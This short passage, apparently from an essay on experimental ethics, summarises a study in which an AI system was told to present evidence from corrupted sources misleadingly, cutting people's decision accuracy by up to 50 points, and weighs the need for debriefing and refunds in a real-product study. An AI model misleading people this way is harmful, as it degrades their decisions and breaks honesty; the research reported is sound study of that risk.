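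An experiment with a known right answer is feasible. *The Illusion of Choice* reports one in which an AI system was instructed to give people evidence from corrupted sources and present it misleadingly. This reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding for people by up to 28. The task was artificial, so a wrong answer didn't leave anyone with a bad product. In the headphone study, a wrong answer would leave participants with a bad product, at least for a month, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards and offer a full refund.
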